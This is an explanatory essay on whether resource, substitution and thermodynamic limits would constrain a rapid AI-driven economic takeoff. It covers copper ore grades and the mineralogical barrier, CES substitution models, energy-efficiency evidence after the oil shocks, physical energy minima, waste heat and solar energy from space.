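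Better methods kept the energy needed to produce a tonne of copper about the same between 1930 and 2010, even though ore grades fell. Philibert and Arndt report that it took about 70 gigajoules in 1930, when the average grade was 1.7%, and 69 gigajoules in 2010, when it was 0.7%. Energy use first fell to 53 gigajoules by 1970, largely because open pits replaced underground mines, a large saving that the industry could make only once. It then rose by 30% over the next forty years.

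Binder estimated what would happen if the economy grew and mining technology did not improve. Nearly all the copper ever mined, about 800 million tonnes, is still in use in wires, pipes and machines. Doubling the economy's physical capital therefore means mining roughly another 800 million tonnes. Binder used data on known deposits to estimate how poor the ore would become, and assumed that halving the ore's copper content would double the mining equipment needed per tonne of copper.

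| Size of the economy | Grade of ore that miners would reach | Mining capital per tonne of copper |
|---|---|---|
| Today | about 0.5% | 1 |
| 2 times today | 0.37% | 1.4 |
| 5 times today | 0.25% | 2.0 |
| 10 times today | 0.15% | 3.3 |

These increases are small compared with the growth that causes them. Since 1900, miners have coped with a fourfold fall in ore grade without a large rise in price. An economy ten times larger would require a somewhat smaller improvement than the one they made over more than a century, but in a takeoff they might have only a few years to make it.

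The last row is the least reliable. The estimates come from an appendix that Binder wrote with heavy AI assistance and described as less polished than the main text. Increasing today's stock of copper tenfold would take about 7,200 million more tonnes. The USGS estimates that known deposits hold 1,500 million unextracted tonnes and undiscovered ones another 3,500 million, a total of 5,000 million, which is not enough. But those estimates only go down to 1 kilometre for the most important type of deposit and 2.5 kilometres for another, so better deep-mining methods would raise them.

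### The mineralogical barrier

At 0.15%, miners would also be close to a point where the smooth relation between grade and cost might no longer hold. The geologist Brian Skinner argued that scarce metals such as copper, lead, zinc and tin occur in the crust in two distinct forms.

In ore, copper forms its own minerals, usually compounds with sulphur. A mill can crush the rock and separate the copper-bearing grains without changing them chemically. Ordinary rock contains too little copper to form such minerals. Its copper atoms instead replace other metal atoms inside common silicate minerals such as mica, so a plant would have to break down the silicate itself to extract them. Skinner put the dividing line, now known as the mineralogical barrier, at around 0.1% copper.

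Skinner estimated that producing a tonne of copper from ordinary ore takes the energy in about 4 tonnes of coal at a grade of 0.7%, and about 19 tonnes at 0.1%. Extracting it from mica at the same 0.1% would take nearly 190 tonnes. Nobody has mined copper this way, so Skinner based the last figure on the energy needed to extract aluminium from clay. Skinner thought it optimistic, because it extrapolates a long way and assumes that every step works as efficiently as possible. Large bodies of common rock also contain less than 0.1% copper, which would raise the energy needed further. Tilton's later *On Borrowed Time?* puts the jump in energy from ore to common rock at 10 to 100 times, while Binder cites a range of 100 to 1,000 times.

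The barrier argument also depends on a gap in the distribution of ores, with a lot of copper in rich deposits, a lot in ordinary rock and little in between. If so, miners could not move gradually to poorer rock, and the log-normal curve in the Schwerhoff–Stuermer model would be wrong in the range that matters most for the distant future. Gerst could neither confirm nor refute the gap in a 2008 study of copper deposits, which Schwerhoff and Stuermer use for their data. Tilton points out that few people have studied how to process very poor ore, because there is no commercial reason to do so yet.

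Sweden's Aitik mine shows that 0.1% is not a sharp limit. Its ore averages 0.22% copper, and it accepts rock with as little as 0.06%, according to Wellmer and colleagues. Gold and silver help pay for this, making up about 40% of the average ore's value by their figures. Aitik is good evidence that miners can profitably work very poor ore of the usual kind. But its copper is still in copper minerals, so the mine is no evidence that they could extract copper from mica.

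At today's rate of use, the barrier is a long way off. Wellmer and colleagues estimate that 6.7 billion tonnes of copper remain in ore at or above Aitik's cutoff grade, enough for about 325 years. They extended a historical curve to get this figure, and they acknowledge that this method can be badly wrong. Another curve fits the record since 1959 almost perfectly and implies that copper will run out in less than 16 years. Other estimates of all the copper that people will ever mine range from 1.3 to 6.4 billion tonnes.

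Even reaching the barrier would not necessarily end growth. Schwerhoff and Stuermer find that if one of their curves has a sudden break, there is one steady path before it and another after it. If the break made copper harder to extract, the price would jump and then level off again. A superintelligence might find a much cheaper way to break down silicates, but that would require new chemistry, not just a better version of today's mills.

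### By-products and seabed nodules

Reserves refill differently for metals that miners get only as by-products. Copper mines supply most of the world's selenium and tellurium, and 71% of silver comes from mines that also produce zinc, lead, copper or gold. Philibert and Arndt note that only one mine in the world, in Morocco, is a true cobalt mine. Everywhere else, cobalt comes out with copper or nickel.

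If the price of tellurium doubles, refiners may recover more of what passes through their plants, but nobody will open a copper mine for the tellurium. Once refiners recover nearly all of it, supply can grow only as fast as copper mining does. Even a common metal can depend on the mining of another. Gallium is twice as abundant in the crust as lead, but its atoms fit so easily into aluminium minerals that it almost never forms minerals of its own.

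Dysprosium, a rare-earth metal used in heat-resistant magnets, occurs in fixed proportions with other rare earths. To get one tonne of it, producers have to mine and process 50 to 100 tonnes of rare earths, most of which they may not be able to sell. Binder estimates that the mining capital needed per tonne of dysprosium would rise sevenfold in an economy ten times today's size, about twice the increase for copper. Better engineering cannot change the proportions in the rock, though it can make separation cheaper or reduce the need for dysprosium.

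The seabed could relieve some of these shortages. Lumps of metal-rich rock called polymetallic nodules lie on the ocean floor at depths of 4 to 6 kilometres. The Clarion-Clipperton Zone in the Pacific alone holds an estimated 21 billion tonnes of them. According to the figures Binder collected, these contain about 270 million tonnes of nickel, twice the reserves on land, and 50 million tonnes of cobalt, more than four times the reserves on land. The 230 million tonnes of copper would help less, equalling about ten years of mining. The USGS's copper totals don't include this seabed copper.

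Vehicles can vacuum up nodules and pump them to a ship, without drilling or blasting. Yet as of 2025 nobody had mined them commercially. Binder attributes this to regulation rather than a lack of technology, since the International Seabed Authority had not finished its rules for mining.

### Why fuels are different

The argument that poorer deposits hold ever more of a resource is weakest for oil. Schwerhoff and Stuermer list 15 million billion tonnes of hydrocarbons in the crust, about 16,000 times the world's reserves of coal, oil and gas combined, but their estimate includes all the crust's organic carbon, most of which is scattered thinly through ordinary rock.

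People who want copper enough can spend more energy extracting it from poorer ore, but extracting a fuel is pointless if it takes more energy than the fuel gives back. Better methods can lower the energy needed, as happened when drillers learned to produce oil from shale, but most of the dispersed carbon is far too dilute to yield a net energy gain. Schwerhoff and Stuermer say that the geological distribution of hydrocarbons is especially uncertain.

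People also burn most oil, so unlike copper, very little of it can be recycled. Binder estimates that about 1,500 billion barrels remain recoverable. Recoverable oil should include all reserves, yet Schwerhoff and Stuermer's table lists 1,770 billion barrels of reserves, so neither number is precise. Building and running an economy twice today's size in the present way would take another 700 to 1,000 billion barrels, and one five times the size would take 2,500 to 3,500 billion. Oil shale, a rock that producers must heat to release oil, might add 1,000 to 1,500 billion barrels at very high cost, which would bring Binder's total only to the lower half of that range. Natural gas and coal would last longer, but an economy that grew fivefold could not keep using oil as it does today.

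## Substitution between materials and other inputs

An economy that runs short of a resource such as oil can keep growing if people find a substitute. The substitute is often equipment rather than another raw material. Krautkraemer's examples include insulation, which replaces heating fuel, and fibre-optic cable, which replaced copper in telecommunications. Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily one input can replace another.

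If copper becomes 10% more expensive relative to aluminium and firms respond by using about 5% less copper per tonne of aluminium, the elasticity of substitution between the two metals is 0.5 (5 divided by 10). At an elasticity of zero, firms use the inputs in fixed proportions whatever they cost, as a carmaker needs four wheels for every car. At an elasticity of one, the mix changes by the same percentage as the relative price, so each input's share of total spending stays the same.

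### When a fixed resource limits output

For a whole economy, the standard formula is the production function with constant elasticity of substitution:

Y = [(1 − γ) X^((ε−1)/ε) + γ (A × E)^((ε−1)/ε)]^(ε/(ε−1))

Y is output and E is the amount of the resource that people use each year. X combines all other inputs, such as machines and labour. A measures how much use people get from each unit of the resource, γ is the resource's weight in production, and ε is the elasticity of substitution.

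Suppose Y, X, A and E all start at 1 and the weight is 0.05, so the resource initially accounts for 5% of costs. The table shows how output changes if the other inputs grow while the resource supply stays fixed.

| Growth of other inputs | Output if ε = 0.25 | Output if ε = 0.5 | Output if ε = 0.75 | Output if ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.8 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| 10 times | 2.7 | 6.9 | 8.5 | 8.9 |
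| 100 times | 2.7 | 17 | 61 | 79 |
| Without limit | 2.7 | 20 | 8,000 | no cap |

When the elasticity is below one, the exponent (ε−1)/ε is negative, so the term containing X shrinks towards zero as X grows. What remains is a cap on output:

Highest possible Y = γ^(ε/(ε−1)) × A × E

At an elasticity of 0.25, the first factor is 0.05^(−1/3), or about 2.7. At 0.5, it is 0.05^(−1), or 20. At exactly one, the formula becomes Y = X^0.95 × (A × E)^0.05, which has no cap, although each doubling of the other inputs raises output by only 93%. Above one, the economy can produce output without any of the resource. At an elasticity of 2, losing all of it would reduce output by only about 10%.

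The first row is almost the same in every column, so we can tell very little about how far an economy can grow from the fact that it has doubled comfortably with a fixed resource. The last row is extremely sensitive to the elasticity. The formula also assumes that the elasticity stays constant even when machines become a hundred times more plentiful relative to energy, and nobody has observed an economy like that. The caps therefore illustrate how the limit works and are not forecasts.

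### Using up a finite stock

The table describes a steady flow, such as sunlight or a mine that produces the same tonnage every year. The classic theoretical papers deal with a harder case, in which people use up a finite stock. Papers by Partha Dasgupta and Geoffrey Heal, Robert Solow, and Joseph Stiglitz appeared in a 1974 special issue of the *Review of Economic Studies*. *Finite Resources and the World Economy* (Hassler, Krusell and Olovsson, 2021) connects that special issue with the 1973 oil shock.

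In Krautkraemer's summary of this work, the answer again depends on whether the elasticity between capital and the resource is above or below one. If it is above one, the economy can grow even as its use of the resource falls to zero, provided the return on new capital stays high enough for people to keep investing. If it is below one, there is a limit to how much output each barrel or tonne can yield, so a finite stock can support only a finite total output, and production must eventually fall.

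If the elasticity is exactly one, output can last only if capital's share of income is larger than the resource's. Capital typically earns about 30% of income and energy about 5%, so this condition is easy to meet. But if people value consumption today above consumption later, they will not save enough to make up for the dwindling resource. Technical progress can make up the shortfall, because getting more output from each barrel of oil has the same effect as finding more oil.

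Robert Ayres, a physicist who became an economist, accepted Solow's mathematics but not the physics behind it. In *On the Practical Limits to Substitution*, Ayres (2005) objected that the model measures capital and resources in money and leaves out the properties of real materials. In the model, at an elasticity of one, an economy with enough machines could run on a thimble of oil a year, although most physical tasks need some minimum of energy. Solow had told an earlier critic that the model was meant for perhaps 60 or 70 years, not for an infinite future. That defence is fair at ordinary growth rates but weaker for a takeoff, which could fit several generations of growth into a few years.

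### What a superintelligence could change

The cap does not depend on X, so once output is close to it, more robots, factories and AI workers add almost nothing, however capable they are, unless they increase A or E. Increasing E means more mines and power plants. If E is fixed, a superintelligence would have to increase A by getting more output from each unit of the resource. Economists call this resource-saving technical change, and it raises the cap in proportion to A.

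At an elasticity of 0.25, an economy could become a hundred times larger only if A × E rose at least 37-fold. At 0.5, A × E would have to rise at least fivefold. New knowledge could also raise the elasticity, for instance if chemists invented a material that did the same job as a scarce metal. Raising the elasticity could matter more than any improvement in efficiency, since the cap rises from 2.7 to 20 when the elasticity goes from 0.25 to 0.5. Such a change is also harder to predict from past data.

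### Energy after the oil shocks

Energy provides the best evidence on how people respond to price changes, because fuel prices have jumped several times and governments record fuel use carefully. *Energy-Saving Technical Change* (Hassler, Krusell and Olovsson, 2012) fits the formula above to American data from 1949 to 2009, with fossil fuel as the resource. It leaves out fuel for private cars because GDP does not count the value of people driving themselves.

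Fossil fuel's share of income followed the price of fuel, whereas it would have been constant if the elasticity of substitution were one. The share was around 3% in 1949, jumped with the first oil shock, fell sharply after 1981 and then rose again. When prices rose, businesses kept burning nearly as much fuel, so they spent more on it.

Given a value for the elasticity, one can calculate A for every year from output, fuel use and spending on fuel. Hassler and colleagues looked for the elasticity that made A change most smoothly, since a country's technology seldom changes sharply from one year to the next. Their estimate was 0.0044, with a standard error of 0.0127, so it is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

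Only elasticities of substitution below about 0.05 implied a believable history of how efficiently Americans used fuel. At an elasticity of 0.8, their efficiency would have had to rise more than 500-fold between 1980 and 1998.

With an elasticity of 0.0044, output in the worked example could rise by only about 1.3% before it hit the cap. Such a low elasticity also helps explain why resource prices are so volatile. Even at an elasticity of 0.05, a 1% shortfall in fuel relative to other inputs raises its relative price by about 20%.

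People were much more flexible over decades, because they invented ways to save fuel. According to Hassler and colleagues, fuel-saving technology (A) grew by only 0.15% a year between 1949 and 1973, which would take more than 450 years to double it. After the first oil shock it grew by 2.44% a year, enough to double in 29 years. It grew fastest, at 3.69% a year, while fuel was getting more expensive up to 1981, and slowed to 1.80% a year while prices were falling between 1982 and 1998.

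*Directed Technical Change as a Response to Natural Resource Scarcity* (Hassler, Krusell and Olovsson, 2021), the published version of this research, reaches the same conclusion about the past. The research's predictions about the future have been less stable. The estimate of energy's eventual share of income was about half in one version of the 2012 model, but a little below 10% for fossil energy in the 2019 version.

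The timing is strong evidence that research responds to prices. It also counts against the idea that a lack of intelligence held energy efficiency back, because American engineers did not become more intelligent in 1973. They had little reason to save fuel while it was cheap. A superintelligence working for firms with cheap fuel might likewise work on something else.

But research on saving fuel seems to have slowed other productivity growth. Hassler and colleagues found that when the productivity of machines and labour grew one percentage point faster, energy-saving technology tended to grow 1.23 points slower. They interpret this as firms dividing a limited supply of research effort between the two. If so, AI that did the work of many more researchers could speed up both, which is one of the better arguments for expecting intelligence to loosen material limits. The relationship comes from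 a single country, though, and the productivity slowdown of the 1970s may have had other causes.

Economists cannot observe A directly, so their estimates of it also include changes unrelated to invention. If Americans import steel that they used to make, or spend more on haircuts and less on cars, GDP per unit of fuel rises, and the rise is counted as better technology. Krautkraemer reported that the energy used per dollar of American GDP fell by almost half between 1949 and 2000, mostly after 1970. Total energy use still tripled, as the population doubled and people became richer.

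### Substitution in a fast-growing economy

Which elasticity would matter in a takeoff depends partly on why the short-run one is so low. Once a firm has bought a furnace, it can do little about how much gas the furnace burns. It can choose a more efficient model only when it buys the next one. Hassler and colleagues compare their model to an economy like this, where firms can choose their mix of inputs before they build but not afterwards.

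In an economy growing at 2% or 3% a year, most equipment is old, so new designs spread slowly. If the stock of machines doubled every year, then after three years at least seven-eighths of the machines would be less than three years old. Builders could change the design of nearly all machines in three years, provided better designs existed. Rapid growth would remove one cause of slow substitution, but it would also leave less time for the research and testing that substitution needs.

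The growth model in *The AI Industrial Explosion* assumes that every industry keeps using its inputs in today's proportions, which means an elasticity of substitution of zero. Binder therefore thinks the model overestimates how much growth would slow as metal ores get poorer, since manufacturers would have many chances to use less metal or switch to other materials. Binder does not estimate how much these changes would help.

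### Substitutes for 62 metals

A single elasticity for energy is a poor guide to how easily particular metals can be replaced. In *On the materials basis of modern society* (2015), Graedel, Harper and colleagues studied 62 metals and metalloids. For each, they identified the uses that together accounted for at least 80% of consumption in 2008. They then searched the technical literature and interviewed materials scientists and product designers to find the best available substitute in each use, and rated its performance as exemplary, good, adequate or poor.

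Half of all tungsten went into the hard carbides used in cutting and mining tools. The best substitute for that use, boron nitride, was rated adequate. Molybdenum was rated a good substitute in lamp filaments, electrodes and tool steels. Every metal received a score from 0 to 100 that combined such ratings, weighted by how much of the metal goes into each use.

None of the 62 metals had exemplary substitutes in all its major uses. For a dozen, the substitutes in major uses were inadequate or did not seem to exist. Aluminium and zinc had moderate to good substitutes, but copper, chromium, manganese and lead did not. For rare earths and platinum-group metals, the best substitute was usually another metal from the same group, which is little help if the whole group is in short supply.

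Graedel and colleagues concluded that substitution has in many cases become disconnected from price, because no suitable replacement exists at any price. This usefully corrects the assumption that markets always find a substitute. It is weaker evidence about what an economy can do with less metal, because buyers can also give up the least valuable uses. If tungsten became very expensive, makers of fishing weights could stop using it long before makers of mining drills had to.

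The ratings also cover only materials that existed at the time, not those that new research might produce. Graedel and colleagues gave two examples of researchers responding to a shortage by developing a new material rather than directly swapping one metal for another. After a civil war in Zaire cut the supply of cobalt in the 1970s, scientists at General Motors and elsewhere developed excellent cobalt-free magnets. When rhenium ran short, General Electric developed turbine alloys with little or no rhenium.

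The new magnets that reduced the need for scarce cobalt were made of neodymium, iron and boron, and versions that have to work at high temperatures often contain dysprosium too. This substitution therefore created new demand for rare earths.

### The age of substitutability

Harold Goeller and Alvin Weinberg of Oak Ridge National Laboratory made the most sweeping case for substitution in *Age of substitutability*, a 1975 lecture published in *Science* the following year. They argued that with enough energy, people could replace nearly every scarce material with an abundant one, and used mercury as their main example.

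Geology gives this some support. Ayres noted that twelve elements, including iron, aluminium, magnesium and manganese, make up more than 99% of the Earth's crust. An economy that relied mostly on these metals, along with glass and cement, would be in little danger of running out of materials.

Ayres replied that people have probably already found the best material for some jobs. For example, transparent plastics beat glass in a few uses, but not in windows. He also saw no plausible substitute for fossil hydrocarbons as raw material for chemicals, and knew of no process other than photosynthesis that could turn carbon dioxide into hydrocarbons. But chemists have known since around 1900 how to make methane from carbon dioxide and hydrogen. The process uses a lot of energy and is seldom profitable, but using energy to replace a scarce material is what Goeller and Weinberg had in mind.

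The argument for substitution is stronger when the thing to be replaced is a service rather than a material. People wanted lamp oil for the light it gave, and Ayres listed the ways they have produced light: torches, candles, oil lamps, kerosene, gas, incandescent bulbs, fluorescent tubes and LEDs. Someone looking only for another liquid to replace lamp oil would have missed electricity, the most important substitute.

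The same distinction applies inside electronic devices. *A self-reliance framework for identifying strategic advanced materials* distinguishes replacing one element in a material with a similar element from replacing the whole material. In the second case, a manufacturer might replace the indium oxide in a transistor with platinum diselenide, if the new material suits the rest of the design.

Even services have some physical requirements. A video call can replace a business trip, but Ayres pointed out that food and building materials still have to be transported, and that the vehicles carrying them cannot be nearly weightless. Replacing a service also tends to require new equipment and sometimes a new industry, so it usually takes longer than changing the metal in an alloy.

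### Copper, dysprosium, iridium and phosphorus

Copper can mostly be replaced, but the substitutes take up more space. Aluminium conducts electricity about 60% as well as copper, so an aluminium wire needs roughly 1.6 times the cross-section to carry the same current with the same losses. Aluminium is so light that the thicker wire still weighs only about half as much as the copper one, and most overhead power lines already use aluminium. Thicker wire is a serious drawback inside a motor or a circuit board, where space is tight, which helps explain why Graedel and colleagues found no good substitute across copper's major uses.

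A partial substitute can still raise the limit on growth a great deal. If aluminium replaced 80% of the copper used today, the same copper supply could support five times as much of the uses that still need copper. Smelting aluminium takes a lot of electricity, however, so the substitution would ease a copper shortage partly by increasing demand for power.

Other materials are poor substitutes for dysprosium, and Graedel and colleagues gave it one of the worst scores for substitutability. But engineers can use less of it by keeping magnets cooler, or avoid it by building motors without permanent magnets. Tesla's original Model S, for example, had an induction motor, which creates its magnetic field with electric currents. Motors without permanent magnets are usually somewhat heavier or less efficient, so a dysprosium shortage would make electric vehicles and robots worse but not impossible.

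Iridium is much rarer. Mines produce around 7 or 8 tonnes a year, almost all of it as a by-product of platinum and other metals. One of its newer uses is in electrolysers, which split water to make hydrogen. In the type with an acidic membrane, the electrode that produces oxygen needs a catalyst that does not corrode, and few materials other than iridium oxide last long enough.

If every electrolyser had to be of this type, the supply of iridium would keep hydrogen production low. Engineers could spread the metal more thinly, and using a tenth as much in each electrolyser would let the same supply make ten times as many. Producers can also avoid iridium entirely by using alkaline electrolysers, which have nickel catalysts and have been in commercial use for about a century. These tend to be bulkier and slower to adjust when the power supply varies.

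Phosphorus in food, by contrast, has an elasticity of substitution of zero. It is part of DNA and of the molecules that all living cells use to transfer energy, so no crop can grow without it. Even a superintelligence could not replace it without redesigning the basic chemistry of life.

Phosphorus is nevertheless one of Ayres's twelve abundant elements, although its only significant ore is the mineral apatite. He thought there was probably enough ore to last a couple of hundred years, with reasonable care. The Institute of Ecology once predicted that "known potential supplies" would run out before 2100. Resources for the Future's *A Worst Case Approach to Mineral Availability* attributed such fears largely to confusion about what terms like this mean.

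Farmers could also use much less phosphorus. An adult needs about 0.7 grams a day, or roughly 2 million tonnes a year for eight billion people. Farmers apply about ten times as much in fertiliser. Much of it ends up in rivers, in sewage or in soil compounds that crops cannot easily use. Ayres suggested engineering organisms to recover the phosphorus trapped in soil, and better biology could make a large difference to that task.

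The need for phosphorus in food also depends on population and diet, not on the size of the economy. If output grew a hundredfold because robots built more robots, farmers would not need a hundred times as much fertiliser. Some batteries contain phosphorus, but manufacturers can make others without it. A resource with no substitute limits the whole economy only if everything the economy produces needs it. Energy comes much closer to meeting that condition than phosphorus does.

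## Physical limits that knowledge cannot move

Some limits on energy and materials are hard limits, set by a law of physics or by a finite total, such as the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Estimates of a hard limit may turn out to be wrong, but no invention can get past the limit itself. Today's practice usually falls well short of the limit, and better knowledge can at most close that gap.

The U.S. Department of Energy (2015) describes this gap for American steel plants with four levels of energy use. Current typical use is what the plants consumed in 2010. State-of-the-art use is what they might consume with the best technology available anywhere. The practical minimum is what they might consume if technologies still in development succeed. The thermodynamic minimum is the least energy steelmaking needs under ideal conditions, which commercial plants typically cannot reach. A superintelligence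 might greatly lower the practical minimum, but it would not change the thermodynamic minimum.

### How much room is left

Iron ore is mostly iron combined with oxygen. Separating them takes at least 6.6 gigajoules per tonne of iron, whatever the method, because iron can release that much useful energy when it combines with oxygen again. If a furnace needed less, you could let the iron rust, collect the energy, and repeat the cycle with energy left over each time, which would make it a perpetual motion machine. Similar reasoning gives a minimum energy for other processes.

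| Process | Physical limit | Good current practice | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iron and steel from ore | about 7 GJ per tonne | about 15 GJ | 2 times |
| Aluminium | about 29 GJ per tonne | about 60 GJ | 2 times |
| Ammonia | about 20 GJ per tonne | about 28 GJ | 1.4 times |
| Fresh water from seawater | about 1.1 kWh per cubic metre | about 3 kWh | 3 times |
| Solar cells | about 70% of sunlight converted | 20–25% | 3 times |
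| Computing | about 3 × 10^19 operations per joule | about 10^13 | 3 million times |

The gaps are approximate because benchmarks differ in what they include. For example, a blast furnace must also melt the iron, and *Theoretical Energy Consumption Analysis for Sustainable Practices in Iron and Steel Industry* puts the minimum for that step alone at about 8.4 gigajoules. For the first three rows, good practice means roughly what Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory calls "world best practice", the most efficient process in commercial use in at least one place. Many plants are less efficient, so copying the best ones would save energy without new ideas.

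Making steel from ore takes about twice the thermodynamic minimum energy, so reaching that minimum would about double the steel produced from the same energy. Any further increase would take more energy. Steelmakers are unlikely to reach the minimum, because decades of engineering have barely changed the ratio of actual to minimum energy use for iron and aluminium, and each further saving tends to need more equipment, such as extra stages to recover heat. A process also reaches its minimum only if it runs infinitely slowly, so production at any practical speed uses more energy.

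*Macroeconomic dynamics in a finite world based on thermodynamic potential* puts the efficiency limit for any conceivable solar cell at about 70% in ordinary sunlight. Concentrating the light with mirrors or lenses raises the theoretical limit to about 87%, but this changes the gap very little.

Computing has far more room to improve. Under Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information releases at least about 3 × 10^−21 joules of heat at room temperature. *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) assumes that one operation on 8-bit numbers erases about ten bits, which gives the limit in the table. Today's chips would have to become about 3 million times more energy-efficient to reach it, which is between 21 and 22 doublings. The current approach to making chips allows only about a 200-fold improvement. Reversible computing,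 which avoids erasing information, could in principle go beyond the limit.

The minimum energy requirements for metals apply to making them from ore. Melting scrap takes much less energy, and some services have no minimum. Moving a crate across level ground takes no energy in principle, because an ideal vehicle would have no friction and would recover all its energy when braking. A perfectly insulated house would need no heating. People could therefore get much more use out of a tonne of steel or a joule of energy even after steelmaking had stopped improving.

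### Why copper is different

Burning off the sulphur in copper ore releases more energy than freeing the metal takes, so the minimum energy the chemistry requires is below zero. Yet producing a tonne of copper takes about 70 gigajoules, mostly because so much rock has to be crushed and ground.

Physics does set a minimum for separating copper from the other atoms around it:

W = R × T × ln(1/x)

W is the energy per mole of copper, R is the gas constant, T is the temperature and x is the fraction of atoms that are copper. W comes to about a quarter of a gigajoule per tonne of copper for rock that is 0.5% copper by weight, and about a third of a gigajoule at 0.05%. A tenfold fall in grade therefore raises the physical minimum by only about a third, while a mill has to grind ten times as much rock.

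By this measure, copper production uses more than 200 times the energy it needs, a far wider gap than for iron. But the formula does not show how to separate the copper atoms without breaking the rock. Miners already get some copper by trickling acid through heaps of coarsely broken ore, which avoids fine grinding, though the most common copper mineral dissolves slowly. A superintelligence could plausibly improve this chemistry. For iron and aluminium, the comparable energy saving is a factor of two.

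### Counting in doublings

People now use energy at a rate of about 18 terawatts, according to Murphy's *Limits to economic growth*. The Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight, of which very roughly 27,000 reaches the land surface. Covering all the land with today's solar panels would produce about 5,500 terawatts and leave no room for farms or forests.

Davidson and colleagues estimate that solar power on Earth could increase the economy's energy capture about 3,000-fold, and that collecting the Sun's whole output in space could increase it a further billion-fold.

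| Source of energy | Multiple of today's use | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Today's solar panels on all land | 300 | 8 |
| Davidson and colleagues' estimate for solar power on Earth | 3,000 | 11.6 |
| All the sunlight that the Earth absorbs | 6,700 | 12.7 |
| Davidson and colleagues' estimate with space added | 3 trillion | 41 |
| The Sun's entire output | 21 trillion | 44 |

The estimate of 3,000 times looks high if it refers to all energy use. That would be 54,000 terawatts, twice the sunlight that reaches the land, so most of the collectors would have to float on the oceans. But even a tenfold error changes the number of doublings by only about three. At 2.3% growth a year, the rate Murphy uses for the past century, energy use doubles every 30 years, so twelve doublings take about 360 years. They would take twelve years if energy use doubled every year.

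### The heat the planet can shed

Almost all the energy that people use ends up as heat, and the Earth can get rid of heat only by radiating it into space. To radiate more, it has to become warmer. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, used a simple model of this balance to calculate the warming:

ΔT = T₀ × [(1 + 4Q / ((1 − A) × S))^(1/4) − 1]

T₀ is the Earth's present average temperature, about 288 kelvin, and Q is the waste heat per square metre. S is the strength of sunlight above the atmosphere, about 1,361 watts per square metre, and A is the share the planet reflects, about 0.3.

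Waste heat now averages about 0.04 watts per square metre, compared with 2.7 watts from the greenhouse gases people have added, so its effect on global temperature is tiny. A hundred times as much waste heat would warm the planet by about 1.2°C, and a thousand times as much by about 11°C. These estimates come from a formula that leaves out feedbacks such as the extra water vapour in warmer air, so the true figures would probably be higher. In a test case where the formula gave 0.36°C, detailed climate simulations gave 0.44 to 0.54°C.

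Waste heat would limit nuclear power, including fusion, well before fuel ran out. Seven doublings of energy use would cause more than a degree of warming, and ten would be catastrophic. If a superintelligence made fusion almost free, we would reach the limit sooner. In *Waste-Heat and Economic Growth in the Very Long Run*, a 2025 model by Curtis and Lugauer, growth can continue in the long run only if people do something about the heat.

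Solar power adds less heat, because most of the sunlight would have turned into heat anyway. It still adds some, because panels are usually darker than the ground they cover. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*, go too far when they call solar power "thermodynamically safe" on the basis of the first point. Suppose the ground reflects 30% of the sunlight and a panel reflects 10%. For every 100 units of sunlight, the panel keeps an extra 20 units on Earth. If it is 20% efficient, it also produces 20 units of electricity, so each unit of electricity adds one unit of heat. A nuclear plant typically adds about three. More efficient cells would reduce the extra heat per unit of electricity, and so would putting panels over dark surfaces such as the sea.

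People could also offset waste heat by reflecting more sunlight, for instance with bright surfaces or shades in orbit. This makes the heat limit less strict than the limit on sunlight, although they cannot collect the sunlight they reflect.

### Elements are scattered, not destroyed

Burning oil uses up its energy for good, but outside nuclear reactions, using an element such as copper only moves its atoms around. Helium is a rare exception in practice, because it escapes from the atmosphere into space.

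People have mined 800 million tonnes of copper. The continental crust contains roughly 600 trillion tonnes, enough for the mined total to double about 19 times. The deposits that the USGS has counted or expects to find would allow fewer than three doublings. Most of the rest is in common rock, beyond Skinner's mineralogical barrier.

Crossing that barrier mostly takes energy. By Skinner's estimate for mica containing 0.1% copper, supplying today's 23 million tonnes of copper a year would take about a fifth of the world's present energy use. Leaner rock would take more. An economy with a hundred times as much energy could easily produce today's copper supply, but if its copper use had also grown a hundredfold, copper would still take a fifth of its energy. Relying on common rock would be a heavy and lasting burden but would not stop growth by itself. This supports Pueyo's view that very advanced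 technology could turn many shortages into a shortage of energy.

### What space would add

The extra billionfold in energy from space amounts to about 30 doublings. Capturing all the Sun's light at the Earth's distance would take about 2.8 × 10^23 square metres of collectors. At one kilogram per square metre, they would weigh nearly as much as Mercury. The solar system contains enough matter, but builders would have to take apart something the size of a planet to use it.

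Most of this energy would have to be used in space, because beaming it to Earth would add waste heat just as nuclear power does. Equipment in space also needs cooling, and Zhu and Zhu point out that a vacuum is a good insulator, so radiation is the only way to lose heat. A room-temperature radiator facing space on both sides needs about a square kilometre for each gigawatt of heat.

Beyond the solar system, distance becomes the limit. Murphy calculates that at 2.3% growth a year, energy use would match the Sun's entire output in 1,300 years and the output of all the stars in the Milky Way 1,100 years later. But light takes about 100,000 years to cross the galaxy. Even if settlers spread in all directions at the speed of light, after a thousand years the volume they could reach would be growing by only about 0.3% a year, and that rate would keep falling. No technology consistent with known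 physics could keep energy use growing exponentially for long on that scale.

### Georgescu-Roegen and Daly against Solow and Stiglitz

Economists have argued since the 1970s about whether thermodynamics also limits production. *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 report whose computer models mostly ended in collapse, prompted Solow and Stiglitz to build their models of growth with a finite resource. The economist Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen and his former student Herman Daly thought these models ignored physics. *Natural resources in the theory of production* (Couix, 2019) follows the dispute up to a direct exchange between the two sides in 1997.

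Solow assumed that the output people can get from each unit of a resource has no upper bound, because otherwise a finite stock could not support any level of consumption forever. Stiglitz's model reaches a similar result through technical progress. Consumption per person can hold steady if

n < λ / β

where n is population growth, λ is the yearly rise in output from technical progress and β is the resource's share of income. If progress adds 1% a year and the resource earns 5% of income, the condition holds for any population growth below 20% a year.

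This seemingly comfortable margin depends on what progress means in the model. Progress of 1% a year has the same effect as getting 20% more out of each barrel of oil every year. After a century, each barrel would do the work of more than 80 million barrels today. No physical process in the table above, including computing, has room to improve that much.

Georgescu-Roegen objected that machines and workers turn materials into products, so adding machines can reduce waste but cannot replace the material that ends up in the product. Daly compared the economy in Solow and Stiglitz's models to a kitchen where the cook makes a cake a thousand times bigger with no extra ingredients, by stirring faster and using larger bowls and ovens.

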